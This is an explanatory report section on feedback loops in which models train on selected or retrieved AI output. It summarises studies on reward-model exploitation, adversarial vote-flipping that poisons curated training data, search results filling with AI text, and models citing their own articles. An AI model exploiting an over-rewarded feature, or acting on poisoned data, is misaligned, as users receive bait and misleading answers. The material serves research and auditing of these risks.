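Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight keeps rising until only the highest-weighted outputs remain. The loop improves the model if users reward quality, even though nobody has trained a reward model, but it amplifies a confident tone if users over-reward that. In the theory, the loop can't create anything that the first model never produced, so existing extremes become more common but no larger ones appear.

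One experiment used a model that generated small pictures in ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. An image classifier stood in for the user and selected pictures for the next round of training. When it selected for pictures it recognized as planes, planes came to dominate within ten rounds. In a second test, it selected for pictures it could classify with confidence. This rule wasn't meant to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes, and their shares grew. An over-rewarded feature could spread through a language model in the same way. When selected pictures made up only a third of each round's training data and the rest were real, the classes stayed roughly even, though the average reward still rose before levelling off.

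### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model writes both sound answers and bait, which scores higher than its quality deserves. At first, 1% of its answers are bait. The selector gives a bait answer twice the weight of a sound one, which corresponds to 0.69 extra points on a reward model's scale.

Under the update rule, the odds of bait double each round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 64 to 99 after six rounds, when 39% of answers are bait. The share rises to 56% in the seventh round, even though outsiders have done nothing since the start. The speed depends on how many candidates the selector compares. If it always compares just two answers, bait doesn't pass half until the sixteenth round.

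Now suppose that half of each round's training data is real and contains 1% bait. If b is the current share of bait, then

b_new = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 2b / (1 + b)

While bait is rare, the doubling and the dilution almost cancel. Its share is only 4% after seven rounds and eventually settles at 7.3%. The result depends heavily on how much real data there is and how clean it is:

| Real share of training data | Bait in that data | Where bait settles |
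|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| 20% | 1% | 61% |
| 50% | 1% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 50%, but half of it is really the last model's output | 1% in the part that is real | 35% |

The last row may best describe a developer who crawls the web. The developer believes half the data is real, but some of that half came from the previous model, and bait settles at almost five times the level the developer would expect.

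### Adding malicious users

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add users who vote against quality on purpose, such as people hired by a rival company. Let φ be the malicious share of users, m(x) the weight they give to output x, and M the average of m over the old model's outputs. With many candidates, the update rule becomes

p_new(x) = p_old(x) · [(1 − φ) · h(x) / H + φ · m(x) / M]

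It follows that honest users' average weight changes each round by

(1 − φ) · Var(h) / H + φ · Cov(h, m) / M

The first term is never negative, because honest users' votes move the model towards outputs they like. The second depends on the covariance, which is positive if malicious users tend to pick the same outputs as honest ones. In that case the model keeps improving for honest users despite the malicious votes. If the covariance is negative, the second term counteracts the first, and whether the model still improves for them depends on which is larger. Wei and Zhang prove bounds of this form for any number of candidates.

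The invented example shows the difference. Suppose honest users weight sound content to bait 2 to 1, and malicious users weight them 1 to 4. The covariance is then negative however few malicious users there are. While bait is rare, its share is multiplied each round by

(1 − φ) / 2 + 4φ

Bait dies out if fewer than one in seven users are malicious, because its growth factor per round is then below 1. When 5% of users are malicious, for example, bait shrinks by about a third each round. Above one in seven, it settles at a share of (7φ − 1) / 3, where φ is the malicious fraction of users. That share is 13% when a fifth of users are malicious. Bait takes over entirely once malicious users exceed four in seven.

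If the malicious users leave, honest users halve the odds of bait each round, so its share falls from 13% to below 1% in four rounds. This exploitation is persistent but not compounding, because it lasts only as long as the malicious users keep voting. To tell the two apart, an auditor who saw bait rise over several generations would need to know whether those users had stopped voting.

### What the attack did to an image model

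Wei and Zhang tested their theory on the same kind of small pictures. They assumed users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, from planes at 10 points to trucks at 1. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on 25,000 selected from them. The attacker could flip 20% of the preference labels.

With honest selection, the model produced more and more planes. When the attacker calculated which label flips would have the most effect, the model drifted towards the least popular classes, and the average reward kept falling. Flipping the same number of labels at random had much less effect. The model still produced a reasonable share of planes and cars, though results varied a lot between runs. An operator who knows only that a fifth of the votes are bad therefore can't tell how much damage to expect.

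A single round of attack did less harm. Honest selection gave an average reward of 6.36, and the attacks lowered it to between 5.47 and 5.65. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so one round mostly cancelled the benefit of selection. The model got worse than that only after repeated rounds, and the attacker adjusted the flips in each one, so the experiment doesn't show compounding as defined here.

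Wei and Zhang conclude that real data is not a defence, because it pulled the model towards the mix of classes in the real pictures rather than towards what users wanted. But an operator who mainly wants to keep bait rare might accept that. The attack also assumes a rival that knows the users' tastes and how many of its flips will get through. The *LLM Hypnosis* experiment showed that ordinary users' votes can plant claims in a language model, but it covered only one round of training.

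Users' tastes may also shift towards what a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. When training used only selected output and users initially preferred planes, planes rose from about 10% of pictures to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real data, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

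With the experiment's settings, the proof that enough real data leads to one stable outcome would require selected output to make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment used 10%. Wei and colleagues note that the constants in the proof are worst cases. The proof shows that a safe level exists but doesn't help in choosing one.

### Search results that fill with AI text

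A loop can also form without retraining if a search system retrieves AI-written pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten Google results for each of 1,000 queries. They added one AI-written page per query in each of 20 rounds, until these pages made up two-thirds of the pool. They compared an AI ranker with BM25, an older formula that matches keywords.

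The table shows the share of the top ten results that AI wrote. The helpful pages combined information from the original results, and the false pages contained plausible but false claims.

| AI-written share of pool | Helpful pages, BM25 | Helpful pages, AI ranker | False pages, BM25 | False pages, AI ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
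| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

Helpful AI pages reached about 80% of the top results, but the accuracy of the final answers barely changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the AI ranker. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the change in sources.

Some of the helpful pages' advantage was probably justified, since about 67% of them were correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. Yu and colleagues also chose how quickly to add new pages to the pool, and the new pages did not depend on which earlier ones had ranked well. The experiment therefore shows that rankers can make AI text already in the pool more prominent, but not that the amount of such text grows as a result.

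The AI ranker's near-perfect record against false pages is only partly reassuring, because it may have rejected them for matching the query poorly. The helpful pages drew on the original results and their keywords, while the false ones were written without them. In the search-agent tests described earlier, some models were much worse at resisting fabricated pages that looked authoritative.

### Answers that feed on themselves

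In *RAG Collapse* (August 2026), Druck and Smith fed the output of one round into the next. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the method that answer engines use. The researchers gave a model real web pages and had it answer a question ten times. They expanded some of the answers into articles, put the articles among the sources for the next round, and repeated the process. For questions about products, places or people, they counted the answers as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same ones. For more general questions, every pair of answers they sampled had to be paraphrases of each other.

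Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all showed the effect. In the most realistic version, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search. In the largest test of that version, the share of product-type questions with collapsed answers rose from 7% to 74%.

In a version that replaced one source per round, the share of product-type questions with collapsed answers rose from 3% to 23% after the first replacement. The models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written sources and 7.4% for human-written ones. Even among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, they cited their own articles 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%. GPT-5.2 gave those marks, so they may not be independent of the preference being studied. Druck and Smith also can't tell whether the models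 favoured their own style or agreed with their own answers.

This loop compounds without anyone having to keep optimizing, but it increases uniformity rather than exploitation. When Druck and Smith ran one question about popular video-game streamers nine times, different names survived each time. A seller could try to steer the process by asking an answer engine for its recommendations and publishing them as an article with one extra product, though Druck and Smith didn't test this.

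The simulations also left out the new pages that other people would publish in the meantime. The classifier GPTZero classified 38.9% of the sources ChatGPT cited for these questions as AI-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. Those figures don't show how many of the sources came from ChatGPT's own answers, the kind that caused collapse in the simulations.

### What feeds compounding and what breaks it

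Retraining the scorer can make its error grow or shrink. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies developers who alternate between training a language model and retraining its reward model on the language model's latest outputs. If the language model finds a weakness, its outputs concentrate there, and the reward model then learns mostly from those outputs. In a small simulation with known true quality, the trained system at first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away, even though the reward model received correct labels. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

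Their remedy compares the scores from the last two versions of the reward model. If a response's score fell after retraining, the old version had probably overrated it, so the method makes the language model less likely to produce similar responses. In a test with a small Llama model, the model trained this way beat the ordinarily trained one in 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. A version with access to the true preferences won 440 to 256. These comparisons came after 500 rounds, so they don't show whether the ordinary reward model's error had been growing.

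Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that exploitation of the reward model generally shrank over four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new preference labels on the latest outputs, using a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked far better than using only the newest ones.

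The two results are compatible because the reward model in the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues used only the 50 most recent examples, while the best method Wolf and colleagues tested kept them all. New labels seem to help most when the scorer still uses old examples and is capable enough to learn from both. The labels also have to come from people who don't share the scorer's preferences, or each new batch will repeat the same error.

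Changing the scorer can also interrupt compounding. If an update removes the extra weight given to bait, the odds of bait stop doubling. Outsiders then have to optimize again, as they would have after the Gemini update described earlier. But content that earlier models produced stays in the training data until someone filters it out.

If several developers filter their data with the same public reward model, their models will tend to favour the same bait, and each developer's output can enter the others' training data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train on each other's output. In this setting, increasing the human-selected share of one model's data can make that model worse for its own users, which can't happen in the theory of a single isolated model. Enough real data in both models' training restores a single stable outcome.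 A developer that cleans up its own training loop may therefore still take in bait from a rival's output.

All of these remedies depend on developers being able to recognize real data. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of degrading training loops offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. Detecting AI writing would solve only part of the problem, because people can write up a model's choices in their own words. For example, a journalist may ask a chatbot for the ten best kettles and then write the article by hand.

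### The goblins in ChatGPT

The evidence so far comes from mathematical models and simulations. No published study appears to track outsiders' exploitation across released versions of a model. The closest account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a fault that involved no outsiders. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

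OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward signal for that personality gave higher scores to answers containing creature words such as "goblin" in 76.2% of the datasets checked. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

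OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse rewarded answers as training examples, and the model then produces words such as "goblin" even more readily. Many of GPT-5.5's training examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its use of these words rose again compared with GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

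This is good evidence that an over-rewarded feature can persist and spread across versions. It is weaker evidence that the effect compounds, because the same reward may have acted again in each round. To test whether reusing the model's answers added to the effect, OpenAI would have had to train a version on those answers without the reward, and it doesn't report doing so. Goblins are also unusually easy to count, while a gradual rise in unjustified confidence would be hard to notice from a few odd replies.

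### A test across generations

Researchers could settle the question for small models by planting exploitative content once and following its effects through five training generations. They should track three features: an over-rewarded one such as a confident tone, a false claim about an invented product, and a harmless phrase that the scorer does not reward. The harmless phrase is a control, because repeated training on a model's own output can make words more or less common by chance.

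Each condition starts from the same contaminated model.

| Condition | What each new generation trains on | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | Only clean, human-written data | How quickly the features fade without reuse |
| Random reuse | Half clean data, half the last model's output, chosen at random | Drift without selection |
| Selected reuse | The same, but an unchanged scorer chooses the output | Growth caused by selection |
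| Relabelled scorer | The same, but people label new outputs and the scorer is retrained each round | Whether fresh labels stop the growth |
| Active outsiders | Selected reuse, plus newly optimized content each round | How much growth depends on new effort |

After each generation, the researchers give the model the same prompts and record the odds that each feature appears in its answers. They also score a fixed set of counterfactual pairs to see whether the scorer's over-reward has changed. People need to judge those pairs only once. Exploitation compounds if the odds of the over-rewarded feature keep rising under selected reuse and rise faster than under random reuse. If the odds rose steadily only when outsiders were active, that would mean the exploitation needs their continuing effort.

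The number of separate training runs matters more than the number of prompts. If 1% of answers contain the feature, 20,000 answers per model will measure its frequency to within about 14%. But two runs of the same condition can produce different results, as the video-game question did. If the natural logarithm of the final odds varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, five runs per condition could detect a difference of about 55% in the final odds. Growth of 10% per generation would produce a difference of 61% after five generations, just large enough to detect. The experiment would take 125 rounds of training, so it is practical only with small models.

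An outside auditor can test released models by saving a set of prompts, web pages and counterfactual pairs and running them on every new version with live search switched off. This keeps outsiders' new pages out of the results, although such pages may still have entered the training data. A rise over several versions could also have other causes, since developers change many things at once. The developer could check whether reused output is responsible by training two small copies of its next model, one with the earlier models' outputs and one with the same amount of other text. If the feature is equally common in both, reused output is probably not driving the rise.
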